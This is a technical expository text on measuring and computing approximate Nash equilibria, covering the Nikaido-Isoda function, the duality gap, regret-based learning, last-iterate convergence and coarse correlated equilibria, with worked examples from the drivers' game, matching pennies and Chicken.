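For the drivers at 0.75, gᵢ is (0.75, 0.25). With α = 2, the step leads to (1.125, 0.375). Its entries sum to 1.5, so we project it onto the nearest distribution, (0.875, 0.125). Moving there gains each driver 0.0625 in payoff and incurs a penalty of 0.03125. Subtracting the penalty and summing over both drivers gives V₂ = 0.0625, compared with a NashConv of 0.25. A smaller α allows longer steps. At α = 1 the projected point is "always left", and as α shrinks to zero, V_α rises to NashConv.

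The zeros of V_α are still exactly the equilibria. V_α is never negative, because choosing y = x gives zero. At an equilibrium, ψ(x, y) is at most zero for every y, and subtracting a penalty cannot make it positive, so V_α is zero. Conversely, suppose player i could gain g > 0 by moving a distance d. Moving a fraction t of the way gains at least tg, while the penalty is (α/2)t²d². For small t the gain is larger than the penalty, so V_α is positive. Equivalently, x is an equilibrium exactly when y_α(x) = x.

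Away from zero, V_α and NashConv are on different scales. If both drivers keep left with probability 0.5 + δ for a small δ, NashConv is about 2δ, while V₂ is δ². When V₂ is 10⁻⁸, NashConv is therefore about 2 × 10⁻⁴. The argument with the fraction t also bounds each player's gain g in normal-form games. The squared distance between two distributions is at most 2, so a player with g ≤ 2α can choose t = g/(2α) and keep at least g²/(4α) after the penalty. Hence g is at most 2√(αV_α). Anyone who stops an algorithm at a threshold for V_α should use this bound or compute NashConv separately.

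Even when V_α is differentiable, following its derivative downhill may stop at a stationary point that is not an equilibrium. At a stationary point, no small change lowers V_α to first order. Von Heusinger and Kanzow prove that a stationary point is an equilibrium if a certain sum of payoff-gradient differences is strictly positive there. In a two-player zero-sum normal-form game that sum is always zero, so the theorem does not apply. In the drivers' game with α = 2, the profile in which both keep left with probability 0.875 is a stationary point but not an equilibrium, and V₂ there is 0.125. The sampling method of Marrinan and colleagues, which minimises V_α from noisy observations of the players' costs, is likewise guaranteed to reach a stationary point.

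V_α is also not twice differentiable in general. In a normal-form game its gradient has kinks where the projection starts to set a probability to zero. Fritz (2023), in *On Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems in Infinite-Dimensional Spaces*, notes that under additional assumptions the gradient is semismooth, which is regular enough for fast Newton-type methods.

### Moving part of the way to the maximiser

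The maximiser of ψ also suggests a direct way to search for an equilibrium. The relaxation algorithm computes a best response for every player and moves the profile part of the way towards them:

new x = (1 − λ)x + λZ(x), with 0 < λ ≤ 1,

where Z(x) is the y that maximises ψ(x, y). Başar (1987), in *Relaxation Techniques and Asynchronous Algorithms for On-line Computation of Non-cooperative Equilibria*, studied an earlier form as a process the players could carry out themselves, since each needs only its own costs and the others' latest strategies. Uryas´ev and Rubinstein (1994), in *On relaxation algorithms in computation of noncooperative equilibria*, proved convergence using the Nikaido-Isoda function.

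Berridge and Krawczyk illustrate the algorithm with two firms that sell the same product. If the firms produce x₁ and x₂, firm i's profit is (16 − x₁ − x₂)xᵢ, so its best response is 8 minus half of the other's output. In the only equilibrium, each produces 16/3, about 5.33. Starting from outputs of (2, 0), the best responses are (8, 7), and with λ = 0.5 the next two profiles are (5, 3.5) and (5.625, 4.5). Over these three profiles, the sum of the firms' deviation gains falls from 85 to about 5.56 and then 0.49.

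As Berridge and Krawczyk state the theorem, the algorithm converges to a unique equilibrium under these conditions:

- The set of profiles is compact and convex.
- ψ is "weakly" convex in x and concave in y, which allows an error that shrinks faster than the distance between the points compared. Every smooth function qualifies.
- Z(x) is a single profile for every x, and varies continuously with x.
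- The error terms from the second condition vary continuously, and the difference between them exceeds an increasing function of the distance between profiles. If ψ is twice differentiable, it is enough that its matrix of second derivatives in x minus the one in y, evaluated at y = x, is positive definite.
- The step sizes λ are positive and shrink to zero, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite.

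Berridge and Krawczyk say that a large class of games satisfies the conditions. The two-firm game satisfies them because each firm's profit is strictly concave in its own output. Normal-form games fail them in general, since Z(x) is not a single profile when two actions tie for best response, and near a tie a tiny change in x can switch the best response from one pure strategy to another. The curvature condition also fails because ψ is linear in both arguments when only one player's strategy changes, so the second derivatives along that change are zero.

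In the drivers' game, the algorithm can cycle forever. Suppose the first driver keeps left with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3. The best responses are right for the first and left for the second. With λ = 0.5, the new probabilities are 1/3 and 2/3, the best responses reverse, and the next step returns the drivers to where they began. NashConv stays at 4/9 throughout. Shrinking the steps damps the cycle. With λ = 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the algorithm is a version of fictitious play, an older process that converges in two-player zero-sum games but not in all games. Replacing the best response with the regularised maximiser also helps. With α = 2 and λ = 0.5, the gap between each driver's probability of keeping left and 0.5 then shrinks by a quarter at every step.

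Berridge and Krawczyk found that a constant λ of about 0.5 gave quick convergence in most of their experiments. They also tried choosing the λ that makes V smallest at the next profile, which took fewer steps but more work per step. Von Heusinger and Kanzow compared the relaxation algorithm with gradient descent on the difference between two regularised values, one with α = 0.02 and one with α = 0.05. In ordinary games, this difference is zero only at equilibria. It is defined even for points outside the strategy sets, so the descent needs no constraints. On the two firms, descent took 3 iterations and relaxation took 26. Across all five test problems, none of which was a normal-form game, descent took 3 to 18 iterations and relaxation took 20 to 50. Each descent iteration solves two maximisation problems instead of one, and the stopping rules differed slightly, but doubling the descent counts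 still leaves them lower on four of the five problems.

### One gradient step instead of a best response

Both V and V_α require solving a maximisation problem for each player. This is easy with a payoff table but may be infeasible when a strategy is, for example, the weights of a neural network. And if strategies are unbounded, the maximum may be infinite. Raghunathan and colleagues replace the best response with a single gradient step of size η:

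G(x) = Σ [uᵢ(xᵢ + ηgᵢ, x₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(x)],

where gᵢ is again the gradient of player i's payoff in its own strategy. They prove that, for small enough η, each term lies between η/2 and 3η/2 times the squared length of gᵢ. G is therefore zero exactly where every player's gradient is zero. If each payoff is concave in the player's own strategy, those points are the equilibria. Otherwise they are only stationary points, and a player at one of them might gain a lot from a larger move.

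When all payoffs are quadratic, G is convex even if the players' own problems are not. In Raghunathan and colleagues' experiments on a two-player game with payoffs of the form x₁ᵀQx₂ plus linear terms, descent on G converged steadily, while ordinary gradient play and optimistic mirror descent diverged, and the extragradient method and Adam were slow. Descent on G used a step size of 0.01 and the other methods used 0.001, because larger steps made them unstable. The exact gradient of G requires second derivatives of the payoffs, which Raghunathan and colleagues approximate with extra first-derivative evaluations.

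All of this assumes that strategies can be any vectors, but probabilities must be non-negative and sum to 1. Adding ηgᵢ to a distribution breaks the second requirement. Subtracting the average of gᵢ from each of its entries fixes this, because the step then keeps the total at 1. Gemp and colleagues show that this version works in the interior of the simplex, where every action has positive probability. It fails at the edge. For example, when both drivers keep left, the adjusted gradient is (0.5, −0.5), so the step would raise the probability of left above 1, and the loss includes the payoff from this impossible move as a gain.

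The other fix is to project the step onto the simplex. The projected point is the regularised maximiser with α = 1/η, so the loss is zero exactly at the equilibria. The table compares the measures on the drivers' game, with η = 0.5 and α = 2.

| Profile | NashConv | V₂ | Step that ignores the edge | Step projected onto the simplex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both always keep left | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
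| Both toss a fair coin | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both keep left with probability 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| One always keeps left, the other right | 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The version of the loss that ignores the edge is 0.5, its highest value in this game, both at the equilibrium "both keep left" and at the profile in which the drivers always fail to match. Minimising it would steer the drivers away from both pure equilibria and towards the coin toss. Gemp and colleagues prove that a player's deviation gain is at most √2 times the length of its adjusted gradient, so a small loss still means that no player can gain much by deviating. A large loss is uninformative, because at a pure equilibrium the bound can be 1 when the true gain is 0.

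Projection corrects the zeros of the loss but reintroduces kinks at the profiles where the projected step first reaches the edge of the strategy set. V_α avoids these kinks because it includes the penalty from the maximisation problem that the projected step solves. Because projection is nonlinear, the loss is also hard to estimate without bias from sampled play.

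## The duality gap, regret and the convergence of learning

NashConv is much easier to handle in two-player zero-sum games than in games like the drivers'. Let the matrix A hold the row player's payoffs, and let x and y be the row and column players' mixed strategies. The row player then expects to earn x · Ay, and the column player expects −x · Ay. Entry i of the vector Ay is what the row player's action i earns against y, and entry j of Aᵀx is what x earns when the column player picks action j. The deviation gains are

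row player: maxᵢ (Ay)ᵢ − x · Ay,

column player: x · Ay − minⱼ (Aᵀx)ⱼ.

The current payoff x · Ay appears in both gains with opposite signs, so it drops out of the sum:

NashConv(x, y) = maxᵢ (Ay)ᵢ − minⱼ (Aᵀx)ⱼ.

In a two-player zero-sum game, NashConv is the most that the row player could earn against the column player's strategy y, minus the lowest payoff to which the column player could hold the row player's strategy x. In these games, NashConv is usually called the duality gap. *Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence* (Zhang, Anagnostides and Sandholm, 2025) uses the duality gap to measure distance from optimality. *Learning in games* (Farina, 2023) calls it the saddle point gap.

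### What a single strategy can lose

By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the highest payoff that the row player can guarantee is equal to the lowest payoff to which the column player can limit the row player. This number is the value of the game, v. Subtracting and adding v splits the gap in two:

NashConv(x, y) = [v − minⱼ (Aᵀx)ⱼ] + [maxᵢ (Ay)ᵢ − v].

The bracket containing x is the row player's loss, the amount by which the worst-case payoff of x falls short of the value. The bracket containing y is the column player's loss. Each loss is nonnegative and independent of the other player's strategy. In a zero-sum game, a single strategy can therefore be called exploitable without specifying the opponent's strategy, which is the traditional sense of the word that Ganzfried describes.

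A player's loss can differ from its deviation gain. In the earlier matching-pennies profile, the row player, who wins if the coins match, always shows heads, and the column player tosses a fair coin. Their deviation gains are 0 and 1, but their losses are 1 and 0. The row player's loss is 1 because always showing heads could lose every round, which is 1 below the game's value of 0. The column player's loss is 0 because a fair coin cannot lose on average. The column player's deviation gain comes from the weakness of the row player's strategy.

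Any two strategies with zero loss form an equilibrium, so one can compute them separately and then combine them. This fails in the drivers' game. "Always keep left" and "always keep right" each belong to an equilibrium, but if one driver keeps left and the other keeps right, NashConv is 2, the highest possible. The equilibria also have different payoffs, so there is no single value from which to measure a loss.

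In a large game, v is often unknown, so one cannot compute the two losses separately. Computing their sum does not require v, and each loss is at most the sum. If NashConv(x, y) is 0.01 for some y, then x guarantees a payoff within 0.01 of the best possible guarantee.

The split also helps interpret the factor of one half in OpenSpiel's definition of exploitability. Suppose an agent uses x as row player and y as column player, and a coin toss decides which role it plays. This game is symmetric, so its value is zero. In the worst case, the agent earns minⱼ (Aᵀx)ⱼ as row player and −maxᵢ (Ay)ᵢ as column player, so on average it loses half the duality gap.

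### Convexity and linear programming

NashConv is convex in these games because it is a maximum of linear functions. Intuitively, a single action cannot do better against a mixture of two opposing strategies than separate best responses to each would do on average. Every local minimum of the duality gap is therefore a global minimum, so a profile is an equilibrium if no small change to it reduces the gap.

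A linear program can find the minimum. Its variables are the probabilities in x and y and two extra numbers, s and t:

minimise t − s, subject to (Ay)ᵢ ≤ t for every row action i and (Aᵀx)ⱼ ≥ s for every column action j,

with x and y restricted to probability distributions. For given strategies, the best choice of t is the largest entry of Ay and the best choice of s is the smallest entry of Aᵀx, so t − s is exactly NashConv. At the optimum both numbers equal v.

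The program separates into one problem for x and s and another for y and t. These are dual linear programs, hence the name "duality gap". Any x gives a lower bound s on the value v, and any y gives an upper bound t. The gap, t − s, is the width of the interval that must contain v.

The maximum gain is not convex, even in matching pennies. If the row player shows heads with probability p and the column player with probability q, the row player's expected payoff is (2p − 1)(2q − 1). The table gives the gains at two profiles and at the midpoint between them.

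| (p, q) | Row player's gain | Column player's gain | Maximum | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.65, 0.85) | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 1 |
| (0.85, 0.65) | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 1 |
| (0.75, 0.75) | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |

The maximum gain is not convex, because its value at the midpoint is 0.75 and the mean of its values at the two ends is 0.71. A convex function is never higher at a midpoint than that mean. Each player's gain contains the current payoff, a product of p and q, and such products are not convex. The sum of the gains is convex only because the two copies of the product cancel. Anyone who needs a guarantee for each player can still minimise the sum, since the maximum can't exceed it.

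### The regret identity

Linear programming needs the whole payoff table at once. Zhang and colleagues note that the most effective methods for large games instead have two learning algorithms play each other repeatedly, adjusting their strategies after every round. Regret connects this process to the duality gap.

Suppose the players use strategies xᵗ and yᵗ in rounds t = 1, …, T. Their regrets against their best single actions in hindsight are

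R_row = maxᵢ Σ (Ayᵗ)ᵢ − Σ xᵗ · Ayᵗ,

R_col = Σ xᵗ · Ayᵗ − minⱼ Σ (Aᵀxᵗ)ⱼ,

where the sums run over the rounds. The payoffs from actual play cancel when one adds the two lines. What remains depends only on the totals of the strategies, and by linearity Σ (Ayᵗ)ᵢ is T times what action i earns against the average strategy ȳ. The same holds for x̄, the average of the row player's strategies. Dividing by T gives

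(R_row + R_col)/T = maxᵢ (Aȳ)ᵢ − minⱼ (Aᵀx̄)ⱼ = NashConv(x̄, ȳ).

The duality gap of the averaged strategies equals the players' total regret per round. Farina (2024), in *Online optimization and regret*, uses this derivation to show that the averages form an ε-Nash equilibrium with ε equal to that value. One player's regret can be negative, because a player who changes strategy at the right moments can beat every fixed action, but the two players' regrets cannot sum to less than zero, because NashConv is never negative.

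Matching pennies makes a small example. Suppose that after each round the player who has just lost switches sides.

| Round | Row, column | Row's regret so far | Column's regret so far | NashConv of the round's profile | NashConv of the averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | heads, heads | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | heads, tails | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | tails, tails | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2/3 |
| 4 | tails, heads | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

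After four rounds each player has shown heads half the time, so their average strategies are an exact equilibrium. If the cycle repeats forever, total regret never exceeds 2, so the duality gap of the average strategies after T rounds is at most 2/T. But the strategies played in each round never get closer to equilibrium, because their NashConv is always 2, the largest possible value in this game.

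Dynamic regret compares a player with the best action in each round separately, so it is the sum of that player's deviation gains. The two players' total dynamic regret, divided by T, equals the average NashConv of the profiles they played. In the example, dynamic regret is 8 after four rounds, while ordinary regret is 0.

The identity requires both regrets to refer to the same pairs of strategies. Many solvers update the players in turn, and the column player then learns from the row player's new strategy while still holding its own old one. Nguyen, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms*, show that the identity gains an extra term:

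R_row + R_col = T · NashConv(x̄, ȳ) − Σ xᵗ · A(yᵗ − yᵗ⁻¹).

The extra sum can be positive or negative, so a program that infers the gap from an alternating solver's regrets may overestimate or underestimate it. Nguyen and colleagues correct the identity by scoring each strategy against both of the opposing strategies it meets. These "alternating regrets" add up to 2T times the gap, plus a difference between two payoffs that does not grow with T.

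### How fast the average converges

A bound on regret therefore gives a bound on the gap. Hart and Mas-Colell introduced regret matching in 2000. For each action, it keeps a running total of how much more the player would have earned by playing that action instead. It then plays each action with probability proportional to its total, treating negative totals as zero. If no total is positive, the player can use any strategy.

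The bound for this rule has a short proof. Let r be the list of running totals and r⁺ the same list with negative entries replaced by zeros. Each round adds to r a vector g, whose entries are the actions' payoffs minus the player's expected payoff. The entries of g average to zero when weighted by the player's probabilities, which are proportional to r⁺, so g is perpendicular to r⁺. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared length of r⁺ grows by at most the squared length of g, which is at most m for a player with m actions and payoffs that span a range of 1. After T rounds, the length of r⁺ is at most √(mT), and the player's regret cannot exceed that length. *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* (Anagnostides, Tewolde and colleagues, 2025) gives the same bound for regret matching⁺ (RM⁺), which resets negative totals to zero after every round. When both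 players have m actions, the gap of the averages is therefore at most 2√(m/T).

Multiplicative weights, also called Hedge, plays each action with probability proportional to exp(η × the action's total payoff so far), where η is a step size. For payoffs between 0 and 1, and with η chosen to suit T, the textbook bound on regret is √(T ln m / 2), so the gap of the averages is at most √(2 ln m / T). The table gives the number of rounds after which these bounds guarantee a gap of 0.01.

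| Actions per player | Regret matching | Multiplicative weights |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 400,000 | about 46,000 |
| 1,000 | 40 million | about 138,000 |

These are worst-case figures, and regret matching tends to do better in practice. Nguyen and colleagues report that solvers from the regret-matching family can substantially outperform optimistic mirror descent, which includes a refined form of multiplicative weights, on benchmark sequential games. Regret matching also has no step size to tune, and rescaling a player's payoffs by a constant does not change the strategies it produces.

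Both bounds shrink like T^(−1/2), so halving the gap takes four times as many rounds. *Hedging in games* (2020) shows that plain multiplicative weights cannot avoid regret of order √T. For any step size, some player's regret grows this fast in at least one of three games with two actions per player, one of which is matching pennies.

Optimistic multiplicative weights, which counts the latest payoffs twice as a forecast of the next ones, is faster. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses a regret bound for this method that rises with changes in the payoffs a player faces and falls with changes in the player's own strategy. In a zero-sum game, one player's payoffs change only because the other player changes strategy. If the step size is small enough, the decreases outweigh the increases when the two players' bounds are added together.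 Total regret then stays below a constant proportional to log m, and the gap of the averages shrinks like (log m)/T. Zhang and colleagues note that 1/T is the best possible rate for methods that weight all rounds equally.

Forecasts work less well with regret matching. Farina, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2023) showed in *Regret Matching+* that RM⁺ and its predictive version can be unstable. The strategy depends only on the proportions of the totals, so when the totals are small, a slight change can swing it from one action to another, which makes the opponent's forecasts worse. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues on a game with payoff rows (3, 0, −3), (0, 3, −4) and (0, 0, 1), the predictive version's average converges only at about the T^(−1/2) rate. Farina and colleagues restored bounded total regret by restarting the algorithm or keeping the totals away from zero. Zhang and colleagues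 instead shift the forecast so that the length of the vector of totals never shrinks. Their method, IREG-PRM⁺, reaches the 1/T rate and has no parameters to tune.

### The average and the last iterate

All these rates apply to the average iterate, which is the time-average of the strategies played, and not to the last iterate, which is the strategy played at the end. In the matching-pennies cycle, the average can be an exact equilibrium while the last iterate has the largest possible duality gap.

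With multiplicative weights, the last iterate typically gets worse over time. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) recounts earlier proofs that in zero-sum games the players drift towards the edge of the strategy space, where some actions have almost no probability, even if the equilibrium gives every action a positive probability. The last iterate can also be poor with regret matching. *Last-Iterate Convergence Properties of Regret-Matching Algorithms in Games* (2023) tested several variants on one small matrix game, and the duality gap of the current strategies was still around 0.1 after 100,000 iterations for RM⁺, alternating RM⁺ and predictive RM⁺. The same paper proves that RM⁺ converges if the game has a strict equilibrium, where any player who deviates alone does worse, but mixed equilibria are never strict.

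Using the average strategy is easy when strategies are tables of probabilities, but hard when they are neural networks. Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025), in *The Harder Path*, point out that there is no clear way to average networks' strategies, since averaging the weights of two networks doesn't average their behaviour. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *NashPG*, describe the usual workarounds, which are to train another network to imitate the average or to store many past versions. The average also reacts slowly when payoffs change during learning because, as Zhang and Stella (2026) argue in *Teaching an Old Dynamics New Tricks*, it still includes outdated strategies.

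Several results from 2025 and 2026 therefore concern the last iterate. Nguyen and colleagues give an example in which the order of updates determines whether RM⁺ with half-strength forecasts converges. Their game is rock-paper-scissors plus a fourth action that loses to the other three by 4, 3 and 3. Both players begin by choosing uniformly among the four actions and never use the fourth again. Its only effect is to move them off the rock-paper-scissors equilibrium, where they would otherwise have started and stayed. When the players update simultaneously, the gap of their current strategies never settles below 1/√3, about 0.58, but when they update in turn, their strategies converge to the equilibrium.

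Nguyen and colleagues prove that the alternating version converges to a single equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum normal-form game. They also prove that the gap of the best iterate, the round with the smallest gap so far, shrinks at least as fast as T^(−1/2). This guaranteed rate is slower than the 1/T for the average, but in experiments on 15 benchmark sequential games, the last iterate usually had a much smaller gap than the uniform average. An average that gave late rounds more weight usually had an even smaller gap.

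Li and Huang (2026), in *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?*, prove that the last iterate of IREG-PRM⁺ also converges to a single equilibrium. The length of the algorithm's list of totals acts as the inverse of a step size. This length grows to a finite limit, so the step size converges too. If the equilibrium is unique and the final step size is small enough relative to the payoffs, the gap near the equilibrium shrinks by a constant factor per round. In 216 random games, all 184 runs whose limit they could resolve numerically met the step-size condition, and the predicted and measured rates had a median ratio of 1.000. They also found that near the equilibrium, the squared length grows each round by an amount roughly proportional to the squared gap. A solver can therefore track its progress using the length, which it already computes, and compute best responses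 only occasionally.

Another approach adds a penalty that pulls the players towards a reference strategy. This makes the last iterate converge, but to an equilibrium of the altered game, whose strategies may still be exploitable in the original. Yu and colleagues solve a sequence of such games, using each solution as the next reference, and prove that the exact version converges to a Nash equilibrium, though their neural-network version has no such guarantee. Zhang and Stella avoid the penalty by taking small steps in the direction given by the map from Nash's 1951 proof. With exact payoffs the process converges in zero-sum games, and with noisy payoffs it stays near the equilibria, at a distance that depends on the noise.

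Cai and colleagues show how to convert a guarantee for the average into one for the last iterate. Each player runs an ordinary learning algorithm in private and plays the running average of its proposals. The algorithm needs each action's payoff against the opponent's latest proposal, but the player only sees payoffs against the opponent's running average. Because payoffs are linear, the player can recover the needed payoffs in round t by multiplying that round's observed payoffs by t and subtracting t − 1 times the previous round's. With optimistic multiplicative weights as the private algorithm, the gap of the strategies played shrinks like (log m)/T. The private proposals need not converge, and the players still have to compute an average, so the difficulty with neural networks remains.

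When players see only their own realised payoffs and cannot observe or communicate with each other, the last iterate converges more slowly than the average in the worst case. Fiegel and colleagues prove that no method can then guarantee a root-mean-square gap for the last iterate that shrinks faster than T^(−1/4), whereas the average can achieve T^(−1/2), up to logarithmic factors. At these rates, halving the gap takes 16 times as many rounds for the last iterate and four times as many for the average. The last iterate is slower because an opponent's equilibrium strategy can make all of a player's actions equally good. As the opponent approaches that strategy, the player's payoffs carry less information about which action is better, so the player learns more slowly. Fiegel and colleagues give two methods that achieve T^(−1/4) up to logarithmic factors, but one requires the players to share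 a random number and the other is tuned to a number of rounds fixed in advance. *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (2026) sets out to remove both restrictions.

A reported gap is thus hard to interpret unless its author states whether it belongs to the average, the best or the last iterate.

### Where the identity fails

The regret identity depends on the payoffs from actual play cancelling, and in general they do not. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can dare (D) or chicken out (C).

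| | D | C |
|---|---|---|
| **D** | 0, 0 | 7, 2 |
| **C** | 2, 7 | 6, 6 |

Suppose the players alternate between (C, D) and (D, C). Each earns 2 and 7 in turn, an average of 4.5. Always playing D would have earned a player 0 and 7, an average of 3.5, and always playing C would have earned 2 and 6, an average of 4. Each player's regret is therefore 4 − 4.5 = −0.5 per round.

In the average profile, each player independently plays D half the time and expects (0 + 7 + 2 + 6)/4 = 3.75, while always playing C would earn 4. Each player can therefore gain 0.25 by deviating, so NashConv is 0.5. If the identity held, NashConv would be −1, which is impossible. The last iterate does better than the average here because (C, D) and (D, C) are both Nash equilibria, so every round has a gap of zero, but their average is not an equilibrium.

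Repeating the derivation without assuming a zero-sum game shows what is missing. For any two-player game,

NashConv of the averages = total regret / T + (W_play − W_avg),

where W_play is the players' combined payoff per round during play and W_avg is their combined payoff if they use the averaged strategies independently. In Chicken, W_play is 9 and W_avg is 7.5, because alternating avoids the disastrous (D, D) and independent play does not. The formula gives −1 + 1.5 = 0.5. In a zero-sum game both terms are zero.

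With three or more players, the identity can fail even in a zero-sum game. For example, Chicken becomes zero-sum if we add a bystander who has only one action and receives minus the drivers' combined payoff, but the drivers' regrets and deviation gains stay the same. Cai and colleagues prove that the identity holds in zero-sum polymatrix games, where each player's payoff is the sum of payoffs from two-player games against the others and all the players' payoffs add up to zero.

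Farina (2024) gives a reason not to expect low regret to lead to a Nash equilibrium in games in general. Regret matching reaches low regret in a modest number of rounds, so if low regret always led to a Nash equilibrium, regret matching would solve PPAD-complete problems unexpectedly fast.

### Coarse correlated equilibrium

Low regret does certify something in every game. Picking one of the T rounds at random and playing the strategies from that round produces a joint distribution σ over combinations of actions. In Chicken, σ gives (C, D) and (D, C) probability one half each. The players' actions are correlated under σ, as if both drivers obeyed the same traffic light. Player i's gain from committing in advance to one fixed action, while the others continue to follow σ, is

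maxₐ E[uᵢ(a, a₋ᵢ)] − E[uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)],

where E is the average over action combinations drawn from σ. This is exactly player i's regret divided by T, for any number of players and any payoffs. A distribution under which no player has a positive gain is a coarse correlated equilibrium, and the largest gain measures how far a distribution is from being one. By the bound for regret matching, that gain is at most √(m/T) after T rounds.

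This measure resembles the maximum gain, and the two agree if the players randomise independently. Under a correlated distribution, the gain can be negative, as it is for both drivers in Chicken, because obeying the signal can beat every fixed action. Even when the gain is zero or negative, the strategies left after removing the signal may not form an equilibrium. In Chicken, each driver is left tossing a fair coin, which gives a NashConv of 0.5. Farina (2023) describes a stricter form of regret, internal regret, which is based on replacing one action with another wherever it occurred. Keeping internal regret low leads to the smaller set of correlated equilibria, which still includes the half-and-half distribution in Chicken.

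Learning can also reach the two kinds of equilibrium at very different speeds. In a potential game, a single function records what any player gains by changing strategy alone. The drivers' game is one, since both drivers always receive the same payoff. Anagnostides and colleagues construct two-player potential games in which regret matching comes within ε of a coarse correlated equilibrium after on the order of 1/ε² rounds, but needs exponentially many rounds in 1/ε before its current strategies form an ε-Nash equilibrium. In these games, the action that would improve a player's payoff has built up a large negative total regret, and regret matching does not play it until that total becomes positive again. The wait grows longer at each stage. RM⁺ resets negative totals to zero after every round, and in any potential game it reaches an ε-Nash equilibrium within a number of rounds of order 1/ε⁴.

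## Whether a small gap means an equilibrium is near

A profile can be near equilibrium in payoffs or in strategies. It is near in payoffs if no player can gain much by changing only their own strategy, and every gap measures these possible gains. It is near in strategies if all players choose their actions with roughly the probabilities of some exact equilibrium. A guarantee that a small gap implies similar strategies would be useful, because an exact equilibrium is rarely available for comparison.

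A common measure of how far apart two strategies are is total variation distance, the amount of probability that must move to turn one into the other. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, so it is 0 for identical strategies and 1 for strategies with no action in common. *On Nash-Equilibria of Approximation-Stable Games* (Awasthi, Balcan and colleagues) defines the distance between two profiles as the largest distance for any player. By this measure, the drivers at 0.75 are 0.25 from the coin toss and 0.25 from "both keep left".

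NashConv is not a metric. A metric compares two points, gives the same value in either order, and is zero only when the points are the same. NashConv takes a single profile, and in the drivers' game it is zero at three different profiles. It is not the distance to the nearest equilibrium either, because rescaling the payoffs changes NashConv without changing the profile or the equilibria. The Nikaido-Isoda function takes two profiles, but it is not a metric because it is not symmetric and can be negative.

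### Near an equilibrium the gap is small

Suppose all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and every player's strategy in x is within distance d of its strategy in an equilibrium x*. Then no player can gain more than (2n − 1)d by deviating from x. This can be proved by changing x* into x one player at a time.

1. Moving an amount d of one player's probability changes anyone's expected payoff by at most d, since no two payoffs differ by more than 1.
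2. What player i's action a earns depends only on the other n − 1 players' strategies, so uᵢ(a, x₋ᵢ) ≤ uᵢ(a, x*₋ᵢ) + (n − 1)d.
3. No action beats the current payoff at an equilibrium, so uᵢ(a, x*₋ᵢ) ≤ uᵢ(x*).
4. Player i's current payoff depends on all n strategies, so uᵢ(x*) ≤ uᵢ(x) + nd.

Together these give uᵢ(a, x₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(x) ≤ (2n − 1)d for every action a, so NashConv is at most n(2n − 1)d. Awasthi and colleagues state the two-player case, where each gain is at most 3d.

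The constant 3 cannot be lowered. In the game below, the numbers are the row player's payoffs, and the column player always gets 0.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Centre** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Bottom** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The game has an equilibrium in which the row player chooses top and the column player mixes with probabilities 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, since top and centre both earn 0.9. If the row player shifts 0.1 of probability from top to bottom, and the column player shifts 0.1 from left to middle, centre earns 1 and the row player's mixture earns 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The gain from switching to centre is therefore 0.28, and the bound is 0.3. In a version of the game where left and middle each start with a smaller probability d, shifting d instead of 0.1 gives a gain of 3d − 2d², which is an even larger fraction of the bound.

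The same bound implies that if some player can gain g by deviating, every equilibrium is at least g/(2n − 1) away. A large gap therefore proves that no equilibrium is near.

### A small gap far from any equilibrium

A strategy profile can have a small gap and still be far from every equilibrium. Suppose a player has two actions, which pay 1 and 0.99 whatever anyone else does. In every equilibrium, the player always chooses the first. A player who always chooses the second could gain only 0.01 by switching, but that strategy is at distance 1 from equilibrium, the maximum possible. Replacing 0.99 with a number closer to 1 makes the gap arbitrarily small without changing the distance.

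Within any one game, though, a profile with a small enough gap must be close to an equilibrium. Otherwise, for some distance δ > 0, there would be a sequence of profiles whose gaps shrink to zero while they all stay at least δ from every equilibrium. The set of profiles is compact, so a subsequence would converge. The gap is continuous, so it would be zero at the limit, which would make the limit an equilibrium. But the limit would also be at least δ from every equilibrium, which is a contradiction.

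This argument doesn't specify how small the gap must be to guarantee a given distance from equilibrium. In the example, the gap is 0.01 times the probability of the worse action, so the gap must be below 0.001 to guarantee a distance below 0.1. In general, the required gap depends on the kind of game.

### Zero-sum games: a constant that can be tiny

In a two-player zero-sum game, the gap is at least proportional to the distance. For some positive constant c that depends on the game, every profile z satisfies

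NashConv(z) ≥ c × (distance from z to the nearest equilibrium).

Distance means the ordinary Euclidean distance between the lists of probabilities. The bound holds because the duality gap is a maximum of finitely many linear functions, so its graph consists of flat pieces. Along a straight line from the nearest equilibrium to the profile, the gap starts rising at a positive rate, and because the gap is convex, that rate never falls. Because there are finitely many pieces, these rates all stay above some positive constant. A curved function such as t² has no such bound, since t² divided by the distance t shrinks to zero as t does.

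*First-order algorithm with ln(1/ε) convergence for ε-equilibrium in two-person zero-sum games* (Gilpin, Peña and Sandholm, 2008) used the constant to analyse an algorithm whose number of steps grows like ln(1/ε). Earlier methods of the same type needed on the order of 1/ε steps. *Linear Last-iterate Convergence in Constrained Saddle-point Optimization* (Wei, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proved a closely related bound for all strategy sets with flat faces, whether the game has one equilibrium or many. It also constructed a game with a curved strategy set in which proportionality fails. In its experiment on a random 32 × 32 matrix game, the gap and the distance to equilibrium both eventually fell exponentially.

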